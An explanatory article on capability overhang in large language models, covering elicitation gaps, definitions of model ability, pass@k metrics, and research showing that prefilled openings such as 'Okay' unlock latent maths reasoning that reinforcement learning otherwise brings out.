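# Capability overhang in large language models: hidden abilities and how reinforcement learning brings them out

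## What a capability overhang is

A capability overhang is the difference between what an AI model could do if people used the best possible methods to draw out its abilities and what people have seen it do so far. The term applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model may fail at a task when asked in the ordinary way, but succeed when given different wording, better tools or a little extra training. Companies and governments rely on test scores when they judge whether a model is safe to release, and those scores can greatly understate what the model can do.

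### How developers build a language model

Developers start with a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a very large collection of text such as web pages, books and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. This first stage, called pre-training, covers trillions of tokens and produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token.

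A user gives a base model some text, and software picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This produces the sort of text that tends to follow the user's text, whether or not it is correct. After a maths question, the likely continuations include a careful solution, but also a bare wrong number, a second question (as in an exam paper) and a confused reply from a web forum. The output is therefore not necessarily the best answer the model can produce.

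In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave a factorisation problem to a version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and forced its answer to begin with the word "Chicken". The model then made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead of doing the factorisation. That is a reasonable continuation of "Chicken", after which the model gave high probability to tokens such as "Little" and "McN".

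Many developers now follow pre-training with a shorter stage called mid-training, in which the model still predicts the next token but on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text. For Olmo-3-7B, this mixture contained 100 billion tokens and included machine-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. A modern base model has therefore been trained on a lot of worked reasoning before anyone trains it to answer questions.

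Two further kinds of training turn a base model into something like a product. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to reproduce them. This can be done cheaply. Jack Clark (2023), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 321*, described how Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on demonstrations generated by an OpenAI model. The data cost about $500 and the training about $100. In blind comparisons with the OpenAI model, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times and lost 89. A $100 training run is tiny beside pre-training, so most of Alpaca's knowledge of language and facts presumably came from the base model, and fine-tuning mainly changed how the model used it.

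In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires no examples of good answers. The scores can come from people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or running a unit test (a small program that checks whether code works).

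After these stages, a model usually answers the question it is asked. But developers can only train on the tasks they thought to include, and a model may have picked up abilities in pre-training that no later stage trained. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out those the model gained in pre-training.

### Measuring the gap

A latent ability is one that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Elicitation is any method that gets a model to show an ability it already has, such as a better prompt, tools, more computation or light training. Teaching, by contrast, is training that gives a model an ability it did not have.

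Researchers can measure the elicitation gap, which is the difference between a model's score on a given task with a default set-up and its score with the best known set-up. Nobody can observe a capability overhang directly, because that would require knowing the best a model could ever do.

Take Olmo-3-7B again. Wang and colleagues tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. With a plain prompt the model answered 42% correctly. They then fixed the first two tokens of every answer (a full stop with two line breaks, followed by the word "Okay") and let the model write the rest. The score rose to 78%. That gives:

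elicitation gap = best known score − default score = 78% − 42% = 36 percentage points

On a test of 500 problems, this means about 390 correct answers instead of about 210. The researchers did not change the weights, and "Okay" contains no mathematics, so the ability to solve the extra 180 problems must have been in the model already. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

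The overhang on this test is at least 36 points. The researchers chose their opening by a method that did not use the correct answers, and when they compared it with 500 other openings, the best of them scored up to 1.1 points higher. An untried opening may do better still, and so may a calculator, a longer prompt or a combination of all three. The full overhang is the difference between 42% and the score the best possible method would reach, which is unknown. Finding a better method increases the measured gap without any change to the model.

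The choice of default matters just as much. If the first testers of Olmo-3-7B had begun every answer with "Okay", they would have recorded 78% and seen no gap worth reporting. The size of the gap also varies between models and tasks. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, rose 15 points on the same maths test, from 72% to 87%, when its answers began with "Alright,", but the same opening barely changed its score on a programming test. It therefore makes little sense to describe a model's overhang with a single number. Even the 42% assumes one attempt at each problem, and the model would solve more problems if it were allowed many attempts.

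### The history of the term and its three meanings

AI forecasters first used "overhang" to describe computer hardware. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, dates back to at least October 2012. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware already exists to run many copies of a powerful AI system when someone writes the software for it. The hardware's owners could switch it to the new software at once, so the first powerful system would probably become many almost immediately. If the software arrived while the hardware to run it was still expensive, powerful systems would stay rare for a while.

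Even this older term never had a settled meaning. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the same forum, describes asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting several answers. The most common was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The post dismissed that idea as useless, and a comment below it explained that very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim means nothing until somebody specifies the methods. The post preferred to speak of an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, and advised writers to define the term or drop it. In all these versions, the overhang consists of unused computing power.

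The idea of idle *ability* grew out of experience with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research and now the chief executive of Anthropic, later recalled that the team had found abilities it had not planned for during training, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. The team learned only after the release, from a user's tweet, that GPT-3 could also write the JavaScript code for a website. Amodei said that some abilities come to light only once a million people are using the model, a remark recorded in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, a page of Andy Matuschak's research notes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), on which Clark was the corresponding author, described the general problem. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's overall performance will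 improve as they make it larger, but they cannot predict in the same way which particular abilities will appear.

In the best-known case, models of the GPT-3 family often got multi-step problems wrong when they answered immediately. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt led such models to write out their reasoning and, on many problems, to reach the right answer. The added sentence contains no information about any particular problem. OpenAI had finished GPT-3 well before anyone understood how much writing out the reasoning could improve a model's answers.

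Current models no longer need that prompt. They reason at length without being asked, and OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) notes that they typically spend more effort on harder questions. Developers have trained them to do this. An overhang can close this way, when a model does by default what users once had to know to ask for.

Clark gave the idea this name in March 2023, the week OpenAI announced GPT-4. Clark, who had worked at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4, "like GPT-3 before it, has a capability overhang", and that neither OpenAI nor the firms deploying the model knew the true extent of what it could do. Clark called the applications then on show "the comparatively dumb ones" and said better ones would emerge over months and years as many people experimented. Clark added that not knowing the full range of a model's abilities also means not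 knowing the full range of its possible misuses.

By 2026 the phrase had acquired a business meaning. That January, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that "capability overhang" had kept coming up at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Fortune (2026) reported. She meant the gap between what AI can already do and how shallowly most people and companies use it. OpenAI published two definitions that month. *Ending the Capability Overhang* compares what AI tools can do with how typical users use them, whereas *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what the tools can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. These gaps differ, since a firm can use a tool heavily and gain little from it.

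*Ending the Capability Overhang* also tries to measure the overhang. OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens its models used for each user, and found that a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user on the same paid plan. Among paying business users who were active in a given month, 19% had never used the data analysis tool and 14% had never used reasoning. These figures show how customers use the models but reveal little about the models' limits, and OpenAI concedes that its measure is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the full extent of what the tools can do. A person with easy questions needs few reasoning tokens and may be missing nothing. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in persuading people to use its products more.

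Two essays published in September 2026 brought the newer meaning to a wider readership. In *Frontier Overhangs*, written for the business newsletter Stratechery, Thompson (2026) lists the capability overhang among several problems that AI companies face because their models improve so rapidly. Thompson argues that slower improvement would shrink these overhangs, so a slowdown that Amodei had proposed for safety reasons would also benefit the companies commercially. The same reasoning probably applies to hidden ability, because each new model restarts the search for the prompts and tools that suit it. Thompson also recalls an earlier argument that a change to Anthropic's coding software, more than the release of Opus 4.5, made that model suddenly so much more useful. Such software, which gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, is called a scaffold or harness. Improvement from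 a better scaffold is elicitation, even when it reaches the public as a product launch.

The other essay shows how easily the two meanings can be confused. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, defines the term as the distance between what models can do and what almost anybody does with them, which is a matter of adoption. But one of Mollick's examples is the discovery of an ability. Mollick had not known that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a professional 3D modelling program. Asked to make a trailer for a forthcoming book, the model built an animated scene in Blender and produced a script, voices, music and sound effects, all in 45 minutes.

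The ability Mollick found was not latent in the strict sense, because it appeared in response to an ordinary request. He had never before asked for anything that required it, and more use by more people will reveal abilities like that in time. Olmo-3-7B is a harder case. Testers gave it 500 problems with a plain prompt, and it got more than half of them wrong, although it was able to solve most of them. More users asking in the same way would have gotten more wrong answers.

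## What it means to say that a model can do something

Whether Olmo-3-7B was able to solve the problems it got wrong depends on what "able" means. Under a very loose definition, every model can do everything, while a very strict one counts only the abilities a model shows and so rules out hidden ones.

### Competence and performance

Linguists faced the same problem with people. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated a speaker's competence, an idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, from performance, the imperfect use of that knowledge in real speech. For example, someone who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls the separation of competence from performance a key distinction in mainstream generative linguistics.

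The distinction applies to other skills too. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating without knowing the subject, and a student who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. A test result therefore does not prove competence or the lack of it. According to the paper, when researchers apply the distinction to language models, they almost always ask whether a successful model really has the skill, and rarely whether a failing model has it too.

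Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that a small image generator gained competence before its performance showed it. They trained it on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles, which it had never seen. For part of the training, the request failed, but the researchers could get the right picture by altering the network's internal values directly. Requests started to work only later. This was a toy system producing images 32 pixels wide, and Park and colleagues offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

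*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence, and what it writes when prompted as its performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a case where this helps. In a false-belief test, a character leaves the room, somebody moves an object, and the model must say where the character will look for it. A base model may give the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong one even if it can't reply in the required format. But preferring a correct proof to an incorrect one is much easier than writing a proof, and for most purposes what matters is what a model can produce.

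### Why one right answer is not enough

A definition of ability is far too broad if it counts a model as able to do a task whenever at least one prompt, or one sample of its output, gives the right answer.

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it has some chance of producing any possible text. The same is true of a program that picks tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a program would write a particular five-token answer about once in 10^25 tries. If any chance above zero counts as being able to do something, the random program can answer any question and prove any theorem that has a proof.

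A model can also answer correctly without having the ability being tested if the prompt gives away the answer. If the prompt states that 17 × 24 is 408 and then asks for 17 × 24, the model only has to copy. A tester can check for this by changing the question to 17 × 25 and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. A model that multiplies will answer 425, and one that copies will answer 408 again.

Philosophers discuss similar cases about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) recounts Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and still lacks the ability to hit it. In another of Kenny's examples, a person can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but cannot pick a red one on request because they have no control over the colour. In a recent theory described in the entry, Jaster therefore counts a person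 as having an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) takes a similar approach to models. It counts a capability as present if the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. This excludes the lucky typist, but averaging over prompts could also hide the ability of Olmo-3-7B, whose jump to 78% depended on one particular opening. The paper calls such abilities latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal values) can draw them out, and absent if the model needs training. This leaves open how much prompting a tester should try before calling an ability absent.

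### Ability within a budget

A usable definition has to state limits on the number of attempts, the amount of computation and the amount of outside help. A model can do a task within those limits if it has a high chance, say 95%, of producing a correct result. An ability is latent if the model shows it within those limits but not in one ordinary attempt.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice under finite budgets. This is narrower than the mathematical support of a distribution, which is the set of all outcomes with non-zero probability and would include nearly everything for a language model. They call training that makes behaviours within the accessible support more likely "elicitation", and training that changes the accessible support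 "capability creation", which corresponds to teaching.

One account describes a model's possible behaviours as a landscape. Behaviours in "basins" appear reliably in ordinary use. Those in "tails" are rare, but turn up with enough sampling. Behaviours behind "barriers" require a series of unlikely intermediate steps, as in a long proof or a task with many tool calls, so ordinary sampling almost never reaches them. A final group contains behaviours to which the model assigns zero probability.

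Their mathematics shows why a large improvement can still be elicitation. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Under that penalty, the best distribution the training can reach is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a base model gives the right answer 2% of the time, that right answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and that β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^5, or about 148, which raises the success rate from 2% to 75%. Anyone who sampled a few hundred answers before training could have found a right one. If the base model's chance had been one in a trillion, the same training would have raised it to about one in seven billion, which is still too low to be useful. A weaker penalty would allow a larger increase in theory, but training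 cannot reward right answers if the model never produces one.

Li and Liu use this to argue that the name of a training method is not enough to tell what it did to a model. Supervised fine-tuning can add new behaviour if the example answers come from a stronger model or a long search, and reinforcement learning can merely make existing behaviour more frequent. They accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but attribute this to what accompanies the reward, such as search, tools or feedback from an environment.

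Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiments. They say that accessible support has no unique estimator. It depends on the base model, the sampling method, how answers are marked and the computing budget. A behaviour that appears once in 1,000 attempts probably won't appear in ten attempts but almost certainly will in 10,000. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a training run created an ability, because they assumed different budgets.

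### Pass@k

Researchers usually measure the attempts part of the budget with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with a fixed probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So for one problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a set of problems, testers work this out for each problem and take the average. In practice nobody knows p. The obvious remedy is to put the measured success rate into the formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this consistently gives too low a figure. Its estimator, now standard, starts from n attempts at a problem, of which c are correct:

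estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n without repeats, are all failures. If one of ten attempts succeeds, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Putting the measured rate of 10% into the simple formula gives 41%, because that formula in effect allows the same failed attempt to be picked more than once.

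A base model might solve each of ten problems 2% of the time, while a trained version solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 4 | 8% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far better at one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the 46th. (The averaging has to come last. Putting the trained model's overall rate of 54% into the formula would give almost 100% at 256 attempts, although it never solves four of the problems.)

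In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k, a metric from code generation, to measure the limits of a model's reasoning, and found crossings like this one in real models. A change is sharpening if it raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, and expansion if it raises both. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) measures the difference at large k by subtracting the base model's pass@256 from the trained model's. In the example, that gives −39 points, so the training sharpened the model.

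Averages can hide gains, however. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, say that RL has expanded a model's capability if the trained model solves even one problem that the base model cannot solve in any number of attempts. A model that gained the ability to solve one such problem but lost the ability to solve five others would pass this test and fail the one based on averages. Checking this condition exactly would take unlimited attempts. They used 64, and a base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of failing all 64.

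### What the crossing leaves out

The crossing shows that the base model has some chance of solving more of the problems, but this does not make it more useful. In 256 attempts at each problem, it produces about five right answers and 251 wrong ones, and someone has to tell them apart. This is easy if a program can check the answer, as with unit tests or formal proofs, and hard for a medical diagnosis or a business plan. Taking the most common answer may also fail if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, not to measure its practical use.

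Another problem is that when there are few possible answers, a model can succeed by guessing repeatedly. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on probability problems that had only 30 distinct answers among them. Given 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model got every problem right at least once. Guessing evenly among the 30 answers would solve about 99% of the problems within 128 attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k study for this reason. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, but this helps less than it seems to, because 32 even guesses among 30 answers still succeed about 66% of the time.

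Reading the model's reasoning is a better safeguard against lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues did this for the hardest questions their models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had answered 25 of these questions correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one answer came with valid reasoning. The same was true of five out of six questions from AIME 2024, a much harder competition, with one unclear case left out. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that most of the base model's rare successes were guesses.

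Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring how reliably a model solves each problem. Their metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. In the ten-problem example, the base model covers all ten problems at a threshold of 1% and none at 20%, while the trained model covers six at both. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 1 every threshold counts equally, but at k = 256 about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so a high pass@256 is almost no evidence of reliability.

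Pass@k is least informative about long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%, and a tester who made 128 attempts would most likely see no success. If the model gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the problem 17% of the time. With twenty steps, the model would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts at 30% a step, and about once in eight at 90% a step.

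The training that improved those steps expanded what the model can do, as measured by pass@k, and Wang, Li and colleagues call the result a genuinely new ability. Someone who tested the steps one at a time would see only sharpening. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone making a claim about a long task should specify whether it concerns the individual steps or the whole task. The calculation also assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake, so a model that corrects its errors will do better than calculated.

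Some long tasks also need information that the model can get only along the way. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, a model asked for the nationality of a film's director has to search for the director's name before it can search for that person's nationality. Repeating a single search many times does not help unless the model happens to know or guess the name. They therefore measure success with k attempts and at most T rounds of tool use in each. T must also be large enough to make success possible. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) works out the shortest path for each instance of a grid-crossing puzzle, because with too few moves even a perfect player would fail.

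### Hard cases

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so the tester should first run more attempts and check that the reasoning holds up. If the rate really is 1 in 1,000, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000 attempts. Whether the model has the ability therefore depends on how many attempts the user can run and whether they can check them automatically. This matters for safety because someone trying to break into a computer system can often tell at once when an attack has worked.

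Wang, Li and colleagues would not count such a rare success. They treat a model as incapable of a task if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the highest rate that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row. This threshold depends on the number of attempts in the experiment, but they use it to decide what the model can do. By their rule, the base model in the ten-problem example can solve none of the problems, although it would solve nearly all of them with 256 attempts.

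A model may succeed at a task only when it has a tool. Philosophers distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal make-up, from wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet but still has a general ability to serve. A model that can write a correct program but has nowhere to run it is in much the same position.

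Tools also change what a model can do with a limited amount of computing. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) proves that for any token limit, some problems are large enough that a model with a tool can carry out strategies that a model working only in text cannot. A calculation with a million steps takes a few lines of code, whereas writing out every step would take millions of tokens. Adding the tool counts as elicitation, but the result belongs to the model and tool together. To see how much the model contributes, a tester can give the same tool to a much weaker model. If that model also succeeds, the success is due mostly to the tool.

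An expert's hint is harder to classify because it can contain anything from encouragement to the full solution. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures success on a task without help, with correct results from the necessary earlier steps, and with incorrect results from those steps. The same comparison works for hints. If a wrong hint helps as much as a right one, the hint's content didn't matter. If only the right hint works, the model can finish the task once someone has done the earlier part, which is a narrower ability than doing the whole task.

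Extra attempts can sometimes replace a hint. If an expert tells a model which of eight approaches to use, and the model could have listed all eight itself, it could do without the expert by trying each one, which would take eight attempts instead of one. But if the hint contains an idea that the model would almost never produce, no feasible number of attempts can replace it, and that part of the solution came from the expert.

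## Why ordinary prompts miss abilities

The word "Okay" almost doubled Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500, even though, unlike some expert hints, it contains no part of the solution. This happens because the first few words of an answer largely determine what kind of document a base model goes on to imitate, such as a worked solution, an answer key or a page of further exercises.

### The opening and the continuation

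Wang and colleagues split an answer into two parts. If x is the prompt, c is the opening (the first token or two of the answer) and y is everything after it, then:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The first factor is the chance that the model begins its answer with c, and the second is the chance that it then continues with y. With an ordinary prompt, the model has to generate both c and y, whereas in prefilling the tester writes c into the answer and the model generates only y. Prefilling therefore shows how well the model does after that opening, even if it rarely produces the opening on its own.

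A model's ordinary score is therefore an average over openings, weighted by how often the model uses each one. Wang and colleagues sorted 2,000 ordinary answers from Olmo-3-7B, four for each problem in MATH-500, by how they began:

| Opening | Share of answers | Correct | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop, then a blank line | 29% | 71.6% | 20.8 points |
| Full stop, then a new line | 56% | 24.8% | 13.9 points |
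| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% | 6.8 points |
| All answers | 100% | 41.5% | 41.5 points |

The model adds the full stop because the prompt's last sentence lacks one. After a blank line, the model nearly always continued with "Okay". After a single line break, its most common next words were "Answer" and "Problem". Responses that began with "Answer" reached a correct answer 14% of the time, compared with 1% for those that began with "Problem".

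On the 340 problems where the model used both kinds of opening, answers that began with a blank line were still correct 47 percentage points more often, so the gap did not arise only because the model used the blank line more often on easy problems. Prefilling gives stronger evidence, because the tester chooses the opening. The model scored 77% when the tester started every answer with a full stop and a blank line, and 26% with a full stop and a single line break.

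One problem says that 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and asks how many students the school has. When the answer began with "Answer", the model wrote "1002" and stopped. When it began with "Okay", the model reasoned for 335 tokens and reached the correct figure, 1,251. Answers that began with "To" resembled textbook solutions ("First, we need to find") and were right 57% of the time. Checking phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 5% of the "To" answers, compared with 97% of the "Okay" answers.

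The network's internal values during these answers also resembled its values on different kinds of training documents. "Okay" moved them towards machine-written examples of reasoning, "To" towards mathematical exposition and "Answer" towards short question-and-answer text. "Problem" moved them towards documents that discuss how to reason, but the model scored only 6%. In one such answer, it restated the task and listed the steps without carrying them out.

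### Finding a cue without an answer key

A token cue is a fixed word or two at the start of the answer that changes how the model continues. To find cues, Wang and colleagues first ranked one- and two-token openings by how likely the model was to produce them, averaged over 100 practice problems, and kept the top 20. Olmo-3-7B would begin with one of these about 86% of the time.

They then prefilled each opening on 30 practice problems, sampled 16 answers per problem and measured how far the final answers agreed. Their measure was entropy:

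H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the 16 attempts that gave answer a. If all 16 agree, H is 0 bits. If they split evenly between two answers, H is 1 bit, and if all 16 differ, it is 4 bits. The researchers counted attempts with no final answer as one additional category. They averaged H over the 30 problems and chose the opening with the lowest average. For Olmo-3-7B this was the blank line and "Okay", at 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 bits for ordinary answers.

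This works when correct attempts reach the same answer and mistakes vary. It needs no answer key, but a program must be able to compare the answers. If a model repeats the same mistake, its answers will also have low entropy.

### How much the cue recovered

The cue came from maths practice problems, and the researchers used it unchanged on other tests. The table compares Olmo-3-7B without the cue, the same model with the cue, and a version trained with reinforcement learning (RL).

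| Test | No cue | Cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 45% | 86% | 61% |
| MATH-500 | 42% | 78% | 75% |
| AMC 23 (competition maths) | 31% | 60% | 66% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 12% | 23% | 35% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50% | 70% | 69% |

The cue matched or beat reinforcement learning on three of these tests, but on AIME 2024 it recovered only about half of the gain. Qwen3-14B scored 87% on MATH-500 both with the cue "Alright," and after reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that "Alright" recovered only 35% of the improvement from reinforcement learning when a smaller Qwen model was tested on 120 AIME problems.

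With 16 attempts per problem, Olmo-3-7B solved 94% of MATH-500 without the cue and 95% with it. The cue therefore made success much more frequent on problems the model could already solve occasionally. A user could get the same benefit by taking the most common of several uncued answers, but matching a single cued answer took nine samples and 6.7 times as many tokens.

The cue also lengthened answers from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the model might have scored higher just because it wrote more. Two results count against this. Some other openings produced answers that were twice as long as the cued ones but scored below the model's ordinary 42%. When the researchers cut every answer off at the same length, the cued answers scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Disrupting the usual opening with random tokens did not produce the same gain either. Five random pairs of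 tokens gave scores between 27% and 42%, and adding a random token after the blank line lowered the score from 77% to between 33% and 47%.

### What reinforcement learning did to the opening

If the cue works by changing how an answer begins, reinforcement learning might work partly by making good beginnings more common. In training runs by Wang and colleagues, the probability of each model's cue rose, from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen3-14B. When the researchers gave the trained and untrained models identical text, the models' next-token probabilities differed most at the first two positions of the answer and were similar afterwards.

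They then had one version of Olmo-3-7B start each answer and the other finish it. The base model scored 78% when it continued openings from the trained model, which scored 75% by itself. The trained model scored only 44% when it continued openings from the base model, barely above the 42% the base model scored by itself. In this case, training had mostly changed p(c | x), the choice of opening, and had done little to improve p(y | x, c). Without any training, the researchers also edited one weight matrix in the last layer until the model produced the cue by itself about 95% of the time, and its accuracy rose nearly as much as with prefilling.

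These runs applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. Wang and colleagues accept that the longer training used for commercial models may add abilities that no cue could bring out of a base model.

The trained models could still fail with an unfamiliar prompt. After reinforcement learning, Olmo-3-32B scored 90% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training. It scored 54% with another prompt, which also asked for step-by-step reasoning but required the answer in a box. Adding the cue to this second prompt raised the score to 92%. Training had raised the probability of a good opening much more for the first prompt than for the second. The cue made less difference to models with fuller training. It added 1.6 points for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the chat version, and nothing for the version trained to reason at length.

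### Turning "Chicken" into a cue

"Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training text. To test whether this association gives the word its effect, Wang and colleagues returned to the model as it stood after pre-training and ran a shortened mid-training stage of 10 billion tokens three times. The first run used the original text. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In the third, they kept that change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers. The scores on MATH-500 were:

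| Training text | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" becomes "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| "Question:" also becomes "Okay," | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

The second run made "Chicken" about as good a cue as "Okay". The model began its answers with phrases like "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and then factorised it. Elsewhere it still used the word for a bird or for food. With the full 100 billion tokens, the "Chicken" cue reached 77%, compared with 18% for a model trained on the unedited text.

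"Okay" kept its effect in the second run even though the word no longer appeared in the mid-training text, probably because the model had already learned the association in pre-training. However, the chance that the model would write "Okay" after a blank line fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. What followed "Okay" was as good as before, but almost nobody sampling ordinary answers would have seen it. This model could also reason from other openings. If an ability depended on a single opening that rare, ordinary testing would miss it.

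The third run made the cue ineffective. Given an expression to factorise, the model wrote "Okay," then an unrelated question about solving an equation, and answered that question instead. The surrounding text still mattered. In a similar experiment, another model, SmolLM3-3B, scored 2% when "Okay" followed a blank line but 25% when it followed the marker that introduces reasoning in that model's training text.

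To test an instruction in the prompt, the researchers also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text. Without this edit, the model scored 12% on MATH-500 when told "Think step by step" and 6% when told "Think duck duck goose". With the edit, it scored 15% and 17%. The small rise for "step by step" means little, because the scores are low and the edits to "okay" also improved uncued answers for reasons the researchers did not establish. But the nonsense phrase caught up with the sensible one, which suggests that part of the instruction's usual effect comes from the documents in which it appears.

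How often a word opens the reasoning examples does not reliably predict its effect. "Hmm" opened only 13 of 148,607 examples, but it worked about as well as "Okay" in the original run.

### Why good prompts are hard to find

A short cue such as "Okay" can improve a model's answers more than the kind of clear instruction most people would probably write. Wang and colleagues compared the cues from their own search with prompts from GEPA, a program that uses a second language model to propose better wording. Unlike their search, GEPA uses feedback on which answers were correct. For Olmo-3-7B, GEPA produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67% on MATH-500, compared with 78% for "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, it produced a 64-token paragraph about careful method, which scored 79%, compared with 87% for "Alright,". The researchers ran GEPA once per model, so a longer search might have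 done better.

A cue that works for one model may fail for another. The same search found "To determine" for Qwen3-4B and "The", after a blank line, for SmolLM3-3B. Olmo's cue lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by three points. No opening the researchers tried helped Llama-3.1-8B, which usually gave no final answer. For that model, the opening with the lowest entropy was the end-of-document token, presumably because nearly all the attempts had no answer and so agreed with each other. The cue's position also matters. "Okay" at the start of Olmo-3-7B's first or second paragraph gave a score of about 70%, but at the start of a later paragraph it gave 30% or less, which is below the score with no cue.

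A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion possible two-token openings, and longer prompts add many more. Testing 500 of them on Olmo-3-7B required generating a million answers. A search can't test them all, and one that starts with the openings a model is likely to produce will miss good ones that the model rarely uses. Directly after the prompt, with no full stop or blank line, "Okay" ranked 542nd on average among Olmo-3-7B's possible next tokens, yet the model scored 75% when its answer was prefilled with that word. For SmolLM3-3B, the search never proposed "Okay", which raised the model's score on the programming test from 17% to 46%. The cue the search chose raised it only to 22%.

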